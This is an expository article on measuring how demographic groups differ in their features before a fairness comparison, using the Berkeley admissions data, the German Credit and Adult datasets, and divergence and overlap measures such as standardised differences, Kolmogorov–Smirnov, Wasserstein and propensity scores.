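# Checking how groups differ in their features before comparing them for fairness

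## Why differences between groups complicate a fairness comparison

In a fairness comparison, an analyst checks whether a decision process, run by people or by software, treats two demographic groups differently. The analyst usually computes a rate for each group, such as the share of loan applications a bank approves, and subtracts one from the other. But the groups often differ in other ways, such as age, income, illness or the kind of loan they want, and the difference in the rate may come from those. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973.

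### Berkeley, 1973

That autumn 12,763 people applied to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. The university admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and university officials asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the numbers. (Textbooks often add that the lawsuit took place. It never did, as The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) showed.)

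In a 1975 analysis in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared admissions of men and women department by department, because each department made its own decisions. Of 85 departments, four showed a significant bias against women and six a significant bias against men. When they pooled the departments, adjusting for how hard each was to enter, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, such as English, while men applied more often to departments that admitted many, such as mechanical engineering.

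Two invented departments with round numbers show how this can happen.

| | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 130 (65%) |
| Department 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 330 (33%) |

Each department's admission rate is 5 points higher for women than for men, yet the overall rate is 19 points lower for women. A group's overall rate is the average of its departmental rates, weighted by the share of the group that applied to each department. This gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52% for men and 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 25 = 33% for women. If women had applied in the same proportions as men, their overall rate would have been 57%. So the choice of department accounts for 24 points against women and the departments' decisions for 5 points in their favour, which leaves a gap of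 19 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, tabulated the real figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
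| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Freedman and colleagues then weighted each department by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The rates became 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point difference comes from department A. In the other five departments, the differences are small and roughly cancel.

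### Terms

A *feature* is a recorded characteristic of a person or example, such as age or loan purpose. At Berkeley the feature that mattered was the department. A *group* is the people who share a protected characteristic such as sex or race, and a *fairness gap* is the difference between groups in a decision rate, average score or error rate. The gap that fits Berkeley is the *demographic parity gap*, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterpart Fairness*, define as the absolute difference between two groups' average predictions:

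$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\,E[\hat{Y} \mid Z=0] - E[\hat{Y} \mid Z=1]\,\right|$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 for admit, 0 for reject) and $Z$ is the group. The gap was 9.6 points across the whole Berkeley campus and is 19 points in the invented example.

A *matched comparison* looks only at pairs or sets of people from different groups who have similar features. Comparing men and women within each department is a matched comparison on one feature. Matched comparisons depend on *overlap*, meaning that people with a given set of features exist in both groups. A department with no female applicants, for example, provides no evidence about how it treats women. A table is enough to check overlap on one feature. With twenty features, hardly anyone has an exact match, so analysts often use the *propensity score*, here the estimated probability that a person belongs to one group, given the other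 features. If department is the only feature, an applicant to department B has a propensity score of about 4% for being a woman (25 of 585), and an applicant to department C about 65%. Scores close to 0 or 1 mark people who have few counterparts in the other group.

The case for matching rests on an idea of fairness that *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) splits into two conditions. First, people with similar non-protected features should receive similar predictions, so twins who differ only in gender should receive the same one. Second, predictions may differ between groups only as far as the non-protected features justify. The second condition addresses practices like redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. Black and white residents of a refused neighbourhood were treated identically, but the policy still mostly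 affected non-white people. An analysis that matched people on neighbourhood would have missed this racial gap in loan refusals.

### Is department a fair thing to hold constant?

Bickel and his co-authors did not think their result settled everything. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded, poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) builds on this by arguing that even if every committee judged its applicants evenly, the outcome can still be unfair because of what shaped the choice of department. For example, some departments may have been known to treat women badly, so women avoided them.

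Another objection, which William Kruskal put to Bickel in the 1970s, is statistical. If something outside the data affects both where people apply and whether they get in, men and women within a department may not be comparable. Kruskal's example was state of residence, but technical preparation would also work. If the few women who applied to engineering were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

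Bhadane and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor of this kind and found that the data from the six largest departments could have come from a process in which sex had no direct effect on the decision or from one that discriminated. The paper therefore calls fairness "undecidable" in this case.

That verdict depends very little on what the committees did. For each department, the test takes the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, takes the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two numbers. Only a sum above 1 rules out the innocent explanation. Department C comes closest, but only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there, so its sum can't exceed 0.44. The data would have passed the test even if all six committees had admitted every man and rejected every woman. If the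 hidden factor is unrestricted, the admissions table therefore can't be used to answer the question, though data on applicants' qualifications might help.

### Three sources of a difference

A feature can differ between groups for three reasons. The groups may really differ in the population, the people who assembled the data may have sampled them differently, or someone may have recorded the feature differently. Take an invented hospital file that lists diabetes for 30% of the men and 15% of the women. Any of these could lie behind it:

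- In the city the hospital serves, 30% of men and 15% of women have diabetes.
- In the city 15% of both have it, but many of the men in the file came through a diabetes clinic.
- In the city 30% of both have it, but doctors tested women less often and missed half of their cases.

The file looks the same in each case, as would a larger file from the same hospital, but the analyst should respond very differently depending on the cause. If the difference is real, the analyst has to judge whether diabetes is a legitimate basis for the decision and, if it is, compare men and women with the same diagnosis. If the difference comes from sampling, the analyst can draw a new sample or, with some knowledge of how patients got into the file, weight it back to the city's proportions.

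If the difference in diabetes rates comes from how the disease is recorded, matching men and women on the diagnosis distorts the comparison. Among 100 women, 85 have no recorded diabetes, but 15 of those 85 have the disease. Matching would pair healthy men with a group of women of whom roughly one in six is ill. A model that correctly rated those women as higher risk would then look biased. Fixing this requires retesting patients or auditing the records, since reweighting the existing data is not enough.

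In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) give three examples of group differences in medical imaging. In the first, disease rates differ by race because access to healthcare differs. In the second, doctors refer ultrasound patients at different stages of disease depending on location. In the third, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels varies with the language of the report. They add that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well, and that a metric that suits one explanation may mislead under the other. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) leaves the choice to a domain expert, who has to examine the cause of each disparity.

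Wang and colleagues instead treat both biased sampling and real differences between groups as "systematic differences", because their effects can be indistinguishable. That seems fine for deciding whether two people in a dataset are comparable, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a group with no comparable people, because that depends on whether such people exist outside the sample.

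### A production classifier in 2019

Companies met the same problem in working systems some years ago. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, described a classifier at Google that predicted whether an item broke a product policy; the system then took action against the items it flagged. A false positive meant a penalty for a user who had done nothing wrong. For one sensitive group the false positive rate was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else, and for another it was 2.18 times. (Google did not publish the underlying rates. Most users had not shared their demographics, so the measurements came from the few who had.)

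The groups also had different mixes of items. For one demographic property that the team plotted, the items differed in use case, intended audience and difficulty. Several human raters scored each item against the policy, and among the acceptable items, those from the sensitive group more often scored close to the cut-off. A classifier will make more mistakes on such items whoever posts them, so the team compared false positive rates among items with similar rater scores. A gap remained, "partially explained" by the mix.

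The team could have held the use case constant, but that would have meant accepting a higher error rate on the kinds of item one group prefers. Using rater scores avoids this but assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the raters were unbiased. If raters were quicker to doubt one group's items, conditioning on their scores would hide this recording difference.

Replacing the original linear model with a small neural network cut the first group's ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 and the second's from 1.76 to 1.25. (Beutel and colleagues do not explain why these starting ratios are lower than 5.3 and 2.18; the adjustment for rater scores may be the reason.) So a good part of the gap came from using too simple a model, which suggests that the mix of items explained only some of it.

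Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently across groups whose features or outcomes differ. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable test of fairness. They suggest weighting the whole population by the probability of belonging to a given group, so that its features match the group's, and then comparing performance. They also warn that a badly fitted model can pass this check. Google would have run roughly the same risk if it had stopped at the rater scores.

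### The order of work

The first step is to measure *feature-wise divergence*, which is how much each feature's distribution differs between the two groups. Among applicants to Berkeley's six largest departments, 51% of men and 7% of women applied to department A or B. When a feature that strongly affects the decision differs this much between groups, comparing raw admission rates is close to useless as evidence about the admissions committees.

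The next step, before any adjustment, is to check overlap, because an adjustment will produce a number even where one group has few or no people to compare. The 43% admission rate that Freedman and colleagues computed for women gives department B 13% of the weight, but only 25 women applied there. If B had rejected two more of them, the adjusted rate for women would have dropped by one percentage point. In the extreme case where the features almost identify the group, Pfohl and colleagues find that adjusting for them makes an optimal model's performance gap look fully explained, whatever caused it.

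The analyst should choose how to compare the groups only after checking their features. If the features are similar, a direct comparison is enough. If they differ but both groups have enough people across the range, matching or *reweighting* (counting some people more and others less) can make the groups comparable, provided the difference isn't caused by how the data was recorded. If the deciding variable is missing, as qualifications were at Berkeley, someone has to collect it. If nobody can collect it, or one group has no members comparable to the other's, the analyst should report the raw gap without saying what caused it.

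## German credit applicants: measuring each feature's divergence

The German Credit data is a popular test case for measuring how much groups differ on each feature. It records 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed seven years of fairness research and found only two datasets that researchers used more often.

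### The 690 "men" and 310 "women"

Many fairness studies split the German credit data into 690 men and 310 women. Wang and colleagues used this split to illustrate large differences between groups, comparing loan purpose, age and credit amount. They also ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare whole distributions rather than averages, among applicants with the same loan purpose. They described the two groups' jobs and credit amounts as "quite different" and thought history was the most likely reason. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, used the same split and found that the women were younger, had spent less time in their jobs and were less likely to own a home.

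But the split doesn't separate men from women. The bank stored sex and marital status in a single code. The original code table at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, is wrong, and the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019.

| Code | Original meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 |
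| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | Those women, and single men | 310 |
| 3 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 |

So the 310 applicants labelled as women include all the single men, and 92 of the 690 labelled as men are single women. Single men share a code with women who aren't single, so sex "cannot be recovered", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected release. The age difference may have little to do with sex, because about four in five of the applicants labelled as men were married or widowed, while those labelled as women include an unknown number of single men.

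Other codes were mislabeled too. Loans listed as "radio/television" were for furniture and equipment. Hurlin and colleagues read one housing code as owning a home, but it means renting one, so they actually found that the 310 rented less often.

The file also includes only people who had already passed the bank's screening, and it heavily oversamples loans that went bad. An analyst can still measure how far the groups of 690 and 310 people differ, but the result isn't evidence about men and women.

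### Age: measures for numbers

An invented example avoids these problems. Suppose male borrowers have a mean age of 37 and female borrowers 33, both with a standard deviation of 11, and both age distributions are normal. (The real file as a whole has a mean of 35.5 and a standard deviation of 11.35.)

The *standardised mean difference* is the gap between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

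$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_w}{\sqrt{(s_m^2 + s_w^2)/2}} = \frac{37-33}{11} = 0.36$$

Because $d$ has no units, an analyst can compare gaps across features, such as age and loan duration. But it only reflects the difference between the groups' averages. If men and women both had an average age of 35, with a standard deviation of 14 for men and 7 for women, $d$ would be zero, although most of the very young and very old borrowers would be men.

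The *variance ratio*, $s_m^2/s_w^2$, detects that second case. It is 1 in the main example and 4 in the variant. It does not measure where the groups are centred, and a few extreme values can change it a lot.

For the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the analyst works out at every age what share of each group is that age or younger, and keeps the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_m(x) - F_w(x)\right|$$

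In the example, the largest gap comes at age 35, the midpoint. About 57% of the women and 43% of the men are younger than that, so $D$ is 0.14. The distance doesn't depend on how far apart the ages are, so $D$ would still be 0.14 if every borrower over 60 were 90.

*Total variation* is half the area between the two density curves $f_m$ and $f_w$:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \left|f_m(x) - f_w(x)\right| dx$$

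The total variation between the age distributions is also 0.14, so the curves share 0.86 of their area. An analyst would have to change the ages of 14% of the women to make the distributions match. Total variation doesn't depend on whether those changes are one year or thirty.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages, over the men, the logarithm of how many times more common each man's age is among men than among women:

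$$KL(m \,\|\, w) = \int f_m(x)\,\ln\frac{f_m(x)}{f_w(x)}\,dx$$

For two normal distributions with equal spread this is $d^2/2$, or 0.066. It has two awkward properties. Swapping the groups usually changes the answer, and if some men have an age that no woman has, the answer is infinite. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes both by comparing each group with the average of the two, $a = (f_m + f_w)/2$:

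$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(m \,\|\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(w \,\|\, a)$$

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 0.69, and in the example it is 0.016. Few people have a feel for what 0.016 means. Like total variation, the divergence also stops growing once the groups' values no longer overlap, so comparing 20-year-olds with 30-year-olds would give the same score as comparing 20-year-olds with 80-year-olds.

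The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$W = \int \left|F_m(x) - F_w(x)\right| dx$$

An equivalent method is to sort both groups by age, pair people at the same relative position and average the age gaps, which gives 4 years. This is probably the easiest of these measures to explain to a lender. But it has units, so comparing 4 years with 500 marks requires first dividing each by a standard deviation.

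| Measure | Means 37 and 33, both SDs 11 | Both means 35, SDs 14 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 0.36 | 0 |
| Variance ratio | 1 | 4 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Total variation | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Kullback–Leibler, men to women | 0.066 | 0.81 |
| Kullback–Leibler, women to men | 0.066 | 0.32 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.016 | 0.093 |
| Wasserstein distance | 4 years | 5.6 years |

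Total variation more than doubles between the two columns, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance barely changes. The right-hand column has a surplus of men at both ends of the age range. Total variation adds the two surpluses, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends on the cumulative gap, which reaches 0.16 at the young end and then reverses.

For a numeric feature such as age, the standardised difference and the variance ratio are a reasonable start, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Wasserstein distance can detect differences in shape. Total variation and the two divergences require density estimates, so the analyst has to sort ages into bins or smooth them, and the result depends on the bins or smoothing chosen. If each bin were one day wide, few of the 310 women would share a bin with anyone, and the groups would look far more different than they are.

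A single overlap figure also doesn't show where one group has too few comparable people. In the main example, the age distributions of men and women overlap by 86%, but with 690 men and 310 women, about 13 men and 2 women would be over 60. Matching these men one-to-one with women over 60 would leave about 11 men unmatched. A plot of both distributions makes this shortage easy to see.

The credit amounts in the German file are the real amounts in marks after an unknown transformation that preserved their order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends only on order, so it is the same as for the real amounts, but a difference in means can change. If two women borrow 1,000 and 4,000 marks and two men each borrow 2,000, the women's mean is 500 marks higher, but the means of the logarithms are equal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Wang and colleagues chose therefore suits this feature well.

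### Loan purpose: measures for categories

Loan purpose has no mean and no order. Suppose the invented borrowers want loans for four purposes:

| Purpose | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Furniture | 15% | 30% | −15 points |
| Television | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Business | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, (10 + 15 + 0 + 5)/2 = 15 points, or 0.15. This is the simplest measure for categories, since it means that 15% of the women would have to switch purpose for the groups to match. For the divergences, the analyst replaces the integrals with sums over the four rows. Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.072 from men to women and 0.081 the other way, and Jensen–Shannon is 0.019. If no woman in the sample had wanted a business loan, the men-to-women figure would have been infinite, which is a problem with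 rare categories.

To see which category is responsible for a divergence, the analyst can also turn each category into a yes/no feature and compute its standardised difference, using $p(1-p)$ as the variance. Furniture, at 15% in one group and 30% in the other, gives 0.37, about the same as age.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance works for ordered categories such as savings bands, but not for unordered ones such as loan purpose, because it depends on the order of the rows. The largest cumulative gap is 0.10 with the rows in the order above and 0.15 with furniture first. Wasserstein distance requires the analyst to decide how far apart the purposes are, for example a car loan and a business loan. If every pair of purposes is one unit apart, it equals total variation.

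Hurlin and colleagues used *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 for no association between two variables to 1 for a complete association. It is useful for comparing features with different numbers of categories, but it depends on the sizes of the groups. The shares in the table give a V of 0.19 with 690 men and 310 women, but 0.13 with 900 men and 100 women. An auditor who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that men and women were more alike in the second population.

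Hurlin and colleagues plotted V for every feature in the German file and found none that was strongly associated with both recorded gender and default. Wang and colleagues called job and credit amount "excellent predictors" of both, but they relied on feature importance, which measures how useful a feature was to a particular model. Importance scores from tree-based models tend to be higher for features with many distinct values, such as credit amount, so a high score is weak evidence that the groups differ much on that feature.

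Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis*, needed a measure of this kind to compare ethnic groups in UK surveys on health, energy and housing. They sorted respondents into classes by their answers and compared each group's shares across the classes. They chose one minus cosine similarity over options including Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein (which they call earth mover's distance) because it always lies between 0 and 1. Total variation has the same range, and its value is a share of people. The cosine measure gives 0.06 for the loan purposes above, which is hard to interpret.

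### Missing values

Whether a value is missing is a feature too, and the analyst should compare it first. Suppose the bank failed to record the loan purpose for 5% of men and 20% of women. As a yes/no feature, "purpose missing" has a standardised difference of 0.47, larger than that of any feature so far. Dropping those borrowers hides this difference, and the women who remain may not represent those dropped.

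For a categorical feature, "missing" can be one more row in the table. For a numeric feature, the analyst should report both the difference between groups in the share of missing values and the divergence among people with a recorded value. Replacing missing values with a placeholder such as 0 or −1 would distort the means and the Wasserstein distance. Replacing them with the overall average would make the groups look more alike than they are.

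The German file has no empty cells, but two of its codes can hide missing values. Fabris and colleagues point out that one savings code covers both "unknown" and "no savings account", and one property code covers both "unknown" and "no property". On these two features, a group with poorly kept records would look like a group with no assets.

The version in the R package fairmodels, *Modified German Credit data dataset*, has a separate "not_known" category for savings and checking accounts. Its categories seem to follow the original code table, in which the last savings code meant "unknown/no savings account". In the corrected table, the same code means savings of 1,000 marks or more, so this version appears to list the applicants with the most savings as unknown.

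### Why a p-value is not a measure of divergence

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two populations were really the same. It depends on the size of the difference and on the number of people. For a comparison of two means with equal spread, the test statistic is

$$t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_m n_w}{n_m + n_w}}$$

With $d$ at 0.36, 690 men and 310 women give a $t$ of about 5.3 and a p-value of around one in ten million. If only 60 men and 40 women want a particular kind of loan, and their ages differ by the same four years, $t$ is about 1.8 and the p-value is 0.08. The same age gap is therefore highly significant in the whole file but not significant at the usual 5% level among those 100 borrowers. In very large samples, even a tiny gap can be significant. With a million men and a million women, an age gap of 40 days gives a $t$ of about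 7.

The same applies to tests within loan purposes, such as Wang and colleagues'. To be significant at the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance must exceed about 0.09 for groups of 690 and 310 people, and about 0.28 for groups of 60 and 40. A non-significant result for a rare purpose may therefore only mean that few people borrowed for it. Žliobaitė similarly distinguishes statistical tests, which indicate whether discrimination is present, from other measures, which indicate how much there is.

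A confidence interval is more useful because it shows both the size of the difference and the uncertainty. For $d$, it runs from about 0.23 to 0.50 in the large sample and from −0.04 to 0.77 in the small one, so the small sample is compatible with both no difference and a large difference.

Distances that can't be negative have a further problem in small samples, because chance alone pushes them above zero. Two groups of 60 and 40 drawn from the same population would have an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.17, more than the true distance of 0.14 in the age example. To allow for this, an analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the distance each time to see how large it gets by chance.

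### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 20 features at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the groups are identical. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni: divide 5% by the number of tests, so that with 20 features a p-value has to be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%.
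- Holm: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The guarantee is the same, but the method misses fewer real differences.
- Benjamini–Hochberg: sort them the same way, find the last one that is below 5% times its rank divided by 20, and flag it and everything before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features under 5%.

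Wang and colleagues' other data show how much the choice of correction matters. They compared 990 Black and 9,254 white intensive-care patients on 16 features, and ten of the differences had p-values below 0.05. Seven of the ten remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, eight after Holm (which adds heart rate, p = 0.004) and all ten after Benjamini–Hochberg.

These corrections suit a claim of discovery, such as "these groups differ in heart rate". But they also make it more likely that a real difference is missed, which is a worse error than a false alarm for an auditor checking whether two groups are comparable. To decide whether a comparison is safe, the auditor should look at the size of the difference and its interval for every feature.

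### Where the cut-offs come from

People often call a standardised difference below 0.1 negligible and one above 0.25 serious, and accept variance ratios between 0.5 and 2. These thresholds all come from studies of treatment or exposure effects.

Donald Rubin's 2001 paper on designing observational studies used the example of smokers and non-smokers in the US tobacco litigation. When such groups differ a lot, a regression that adjusts for the differences has to extrapolate from one group into a region where only the other has data. To prevent this, Rubin wanted the groups' mean propensity scores to be less than half a standard deviation apart, and considered variance ratios of one half or two far too extreme. Most people now cite the version in Elizabeth Stuart's 2010 review of matching methods, which accepts standardised differences below 0.25 and variance ratios between 0.5 and 2, even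 though Rubin had given those two ratios as examples of clearly unacceptable values.

Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, in a 2009 survey of programme evaluation, credited a similar rule to a then-forthcoming textbook by Imbens and Rubin. They warned that above 0.25, the result of a linear regression tends to depend on how the analyst specifies it. Their formula divides by the square root of the sum of the two variances, whereas the usual one divides by the square root of their average, so their 0.25 is about 0.35 on the usual scale. The invented age gap of 0.36 is well above a cut-off of 0.25 on the usual scale, but only just above 0.35.

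The stricter figure of 0.1 became popular largely because of Peter Austin, who wrote a series of papers around 2009 on checking whether propensity-score matching had worked in medical studies. He took the figure from earlier work on heart-attack patients by Sharon-Lise Normand and colleagues. The aim was to avoid mistaking leftover differences between treated and untreated patients for an effect of the treatment.

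None of these numbers was derived for fairness audits, where they can mislead because they don't reflect how much a feature matters to the decision. In a simple linear model, a feature's contribution to the gap in approval rates is its standardised difference times the change in approval rate per standard deviation of the feature. Suppose the approval rate changes by 2 points per standard deviation of age and by 20 points per standard deviation of past missed payments. Age, with a standardised difference of 0.36, then contributes 0.7 points to the gap, while missed payments contribute 1.8 points despite a "negligible" difference of 0.09.

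Researchers running a drug trial want to remove any imbalance between the groups, but in a fairness audit the imbalance may itself be the finding, as with redlining.

A well-known cut-off for fairness comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. A group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. Hurlin and colleagues describe this rule as ad hoc. It applies to outcomes, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether two groups' features are close enough to compare.

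I would be wrong to treat 0.1 or 0.25 as a pass mark.

### Dividing by the overall mean

Wang and colleagues compared features by dividing the gap between the group means by the feature's mean in the whole population, rather than by using the standardised difference. Their result changes with the zero point of the scale. In the invented example, with 690 men and 310 women, the overall mean age is 35.8, so the four-year gap gives 0.11. If the bank had recorded years since turning 18, the same gap would give 0.23. If it had recorded year of birth, the result would be about 0.002. The standardised difference is 0.36 in all three cases, except that its sign reverses for year of birth.

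Yes/no features have a similar problem. If 5% of patients receive dialysis and the groups differ by 5 points, the ratio is 1, but it drops to 0.05 if the hospital records "no dialysis" instead.

Dividing by the mean affects the ranking of features in the intensive-care data. The standardised difference, estimated from the p-values and group sizes, is about 0.08 for the organ failure score (p = 0.015) and at least 0.11 for oxygen saturation (p < 0.001). But their ratios are 0.082 and 0.0042, so organ failure seems to differ about twenty times as much. Oxygen saturation varies within a narrow band just below 100%, so dividing by its mean makes any gap look tiny.

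### Differences that appear only in combination

Measuring each feature separately can miss a difference between groups, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose half the men and half the women have a telephone, and half of each group rent their homes while the rest own them. Both features have zero divergence. But if the men with telephones all own and the men without all rent, while the opposite is true of the women, the two features together identify everyone's sex.

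Hurlin and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data without the gender variable. Its approval rates still differed between the 690 applicants recorded as men and the 310 recorded as women (p = 0.02). They then gave every borrower the same value for one feature at a time. Doing this for telephone ownership raised the p-value to 0.52 and barely reduced accuracy, even though telephone ownership was only weakly associated with recorded gender or default. The two p-values are comparable because they come from the same 1,000 borrowers. The tree had presumably been using telephone ownership together with other features.

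An analyst can look for such combinations by estimating propensity scores from all the features at once. When Wang and colleagues did this with the German credit data, the scores completely separated the two recorded groups.

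## Census incomes: testing whether two groups overlap at all

Wang and colleagues found the same complete separation in a much larger dataset, Adult. It comes from a 1994 US census survey and records people's age, education, occupation, working hours and a few other features, along with whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues report in *Retiring Adult* that hundreds of research papers have used the dataset. They rebuilt a larger version from census sources and found quirks in the original that limit how far results on it generalise. Wang and colleagues estimated a propensity score for each of the 4,685 Black and 41,762 white people in Adult. The two groups' scores had "no overlap at all", so the researchers left both Adult and German Credit out of their matched comparisons.

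This result is surprising because it implies that none of the 4,685 Black people is comparable to any of the 41,762 white people on features as ordinary as age and working hours. To judge it, we need to know how differences on single features combine and how to test for overlap on all features at once.

### How small differences add up

Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 16 independent, normally distributed features. Given one person from each group, a classifier that uses a single feature would tell which is which only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

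With all 16 features, the distance between the groups' centres is √(16 × 0.3²) = 1.2 standard deviations, and an ideal classifier would get 80% of such pairs right. With 100 features that each differ by 0.3, the distance is 3 and the classifier would get 98% right. Even if each of the 100 differences were only 0.1, which many analysts would call negligible, it would get 76% right.

| Features, each differing by 0.3 | Combined distance | Pairs ranked correctly | People with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9 |
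|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 58% | almost 100% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 80% | 88% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 98% | 21% |

The last column matters most for matching. With 16 features, most people still have plenty of counterparts in the other group, but with 100, about four in five have a profile at least nine times as common in one group as in the other.

Real features are usually correlated, which changes the sum. The general formula for the combined distance is

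$$D = \sqrt{\delta^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the list of standardised differences and $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations between features. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.3 and all the differences point the same way, 16 features give a distance of only 0.51 and a hundred give 0.54, because each new feature mostly repeats what the others contain. But correlation can also increase the distance. Take two features with a correlation of 0.8, one of them 0.3 higher in the first group and the other 0.3 lower. Independent features would give a distance of 0.42, but these give 0.95, because people who are high on one and low on the other are rare in general.

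Groups can also differ when each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution in both, as in the telephone and housing example. Suppose this is true of education and weekly hours, but more educated people tend to work longer hours in one group (a correlation of 0.6) and shorter hours in the other (−0.6). An analyst could guess people's group correctly 70% of the time by picking the first group for anyone above average on both features or below average on both, and the second group for everyone else. A logistic regression on education and hours would do no better than chance, because it only adds up the features' separate effects. It would need a term for their product.

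### Testing all the features together

The most direct joint test is to train a classifier to predict the group from the features and score it on people it has not seen. If the groups have the same joint distribution, no classifier can beat guessing. With 400 held-out people, half from each group, guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, give or take 2.5 points, so 56% would be good evidence of a difference. When the groups differ in size, accuracy is misleading, and a better score is the share of pairs, with one person from each group, that the classifier ranks correctly.

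The result of this test depends on the classifier. In the education example, logistic regression would miss the difference between the groups. Poor classification therefore means only that this classifier did not find a difference.

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed as a test for whether two samples come from the same distribution, needs no classifier. The analyst picks a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for two identical people and falls towards 0 as they become more different, and compares the average similarity within groups to the average similarity between them:

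$$MMD^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are people from one group, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the other. In the education example, with a common $k$ that falls off over about one standard deviation, the average similarity is 0.364 within each group and 0.333 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 0.061. Shuffling the group labels, as with the single-feature distances, shows whether that could be due to chance. The result depends heavily on $k$. If similarity fell off over ten standard deviations, everybody would look alike and the squared discrepancy would be about 0.0001.

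Both tests can show that the groups differ, but a matched comparison can still work despite large differences, as long as both groups include people with similar features. Maximum mean discrepancy cannot be converted into the share of people who have a counterpart in the other group. To assess this, analysts usually plot both groups' propensity scores on the same axis and look for ranges where only one group appears.

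Unequal group sizes make these plots easy to misread. About 10% of the people in Wang and colleagues' version of Adult are Black, so someone whose features carry no information about race has a score of about 0.10, which might look extreme. Some software settings weight the two groups equally during training, and Wang and colleagues used one in the logistic regression they fitted to intensive-care patients. With equal weighting, the same person would score 0.5, and the scores would no longer be probabilities of belonging to a group in the actual data.

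*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a stricter condition, "interpolation overlap", that doesn't use propensity scores. It holds if each person lies inside the convex hull of the other group, the smallest region without dents that contains all of that group's members. An estimate for such a person interpolates between observed people instead of extrapolating beyond them. But the condition is hard to meet with even a moderate number of features, since almost everyone is unusual in some combination of them.

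### The limit on average differences

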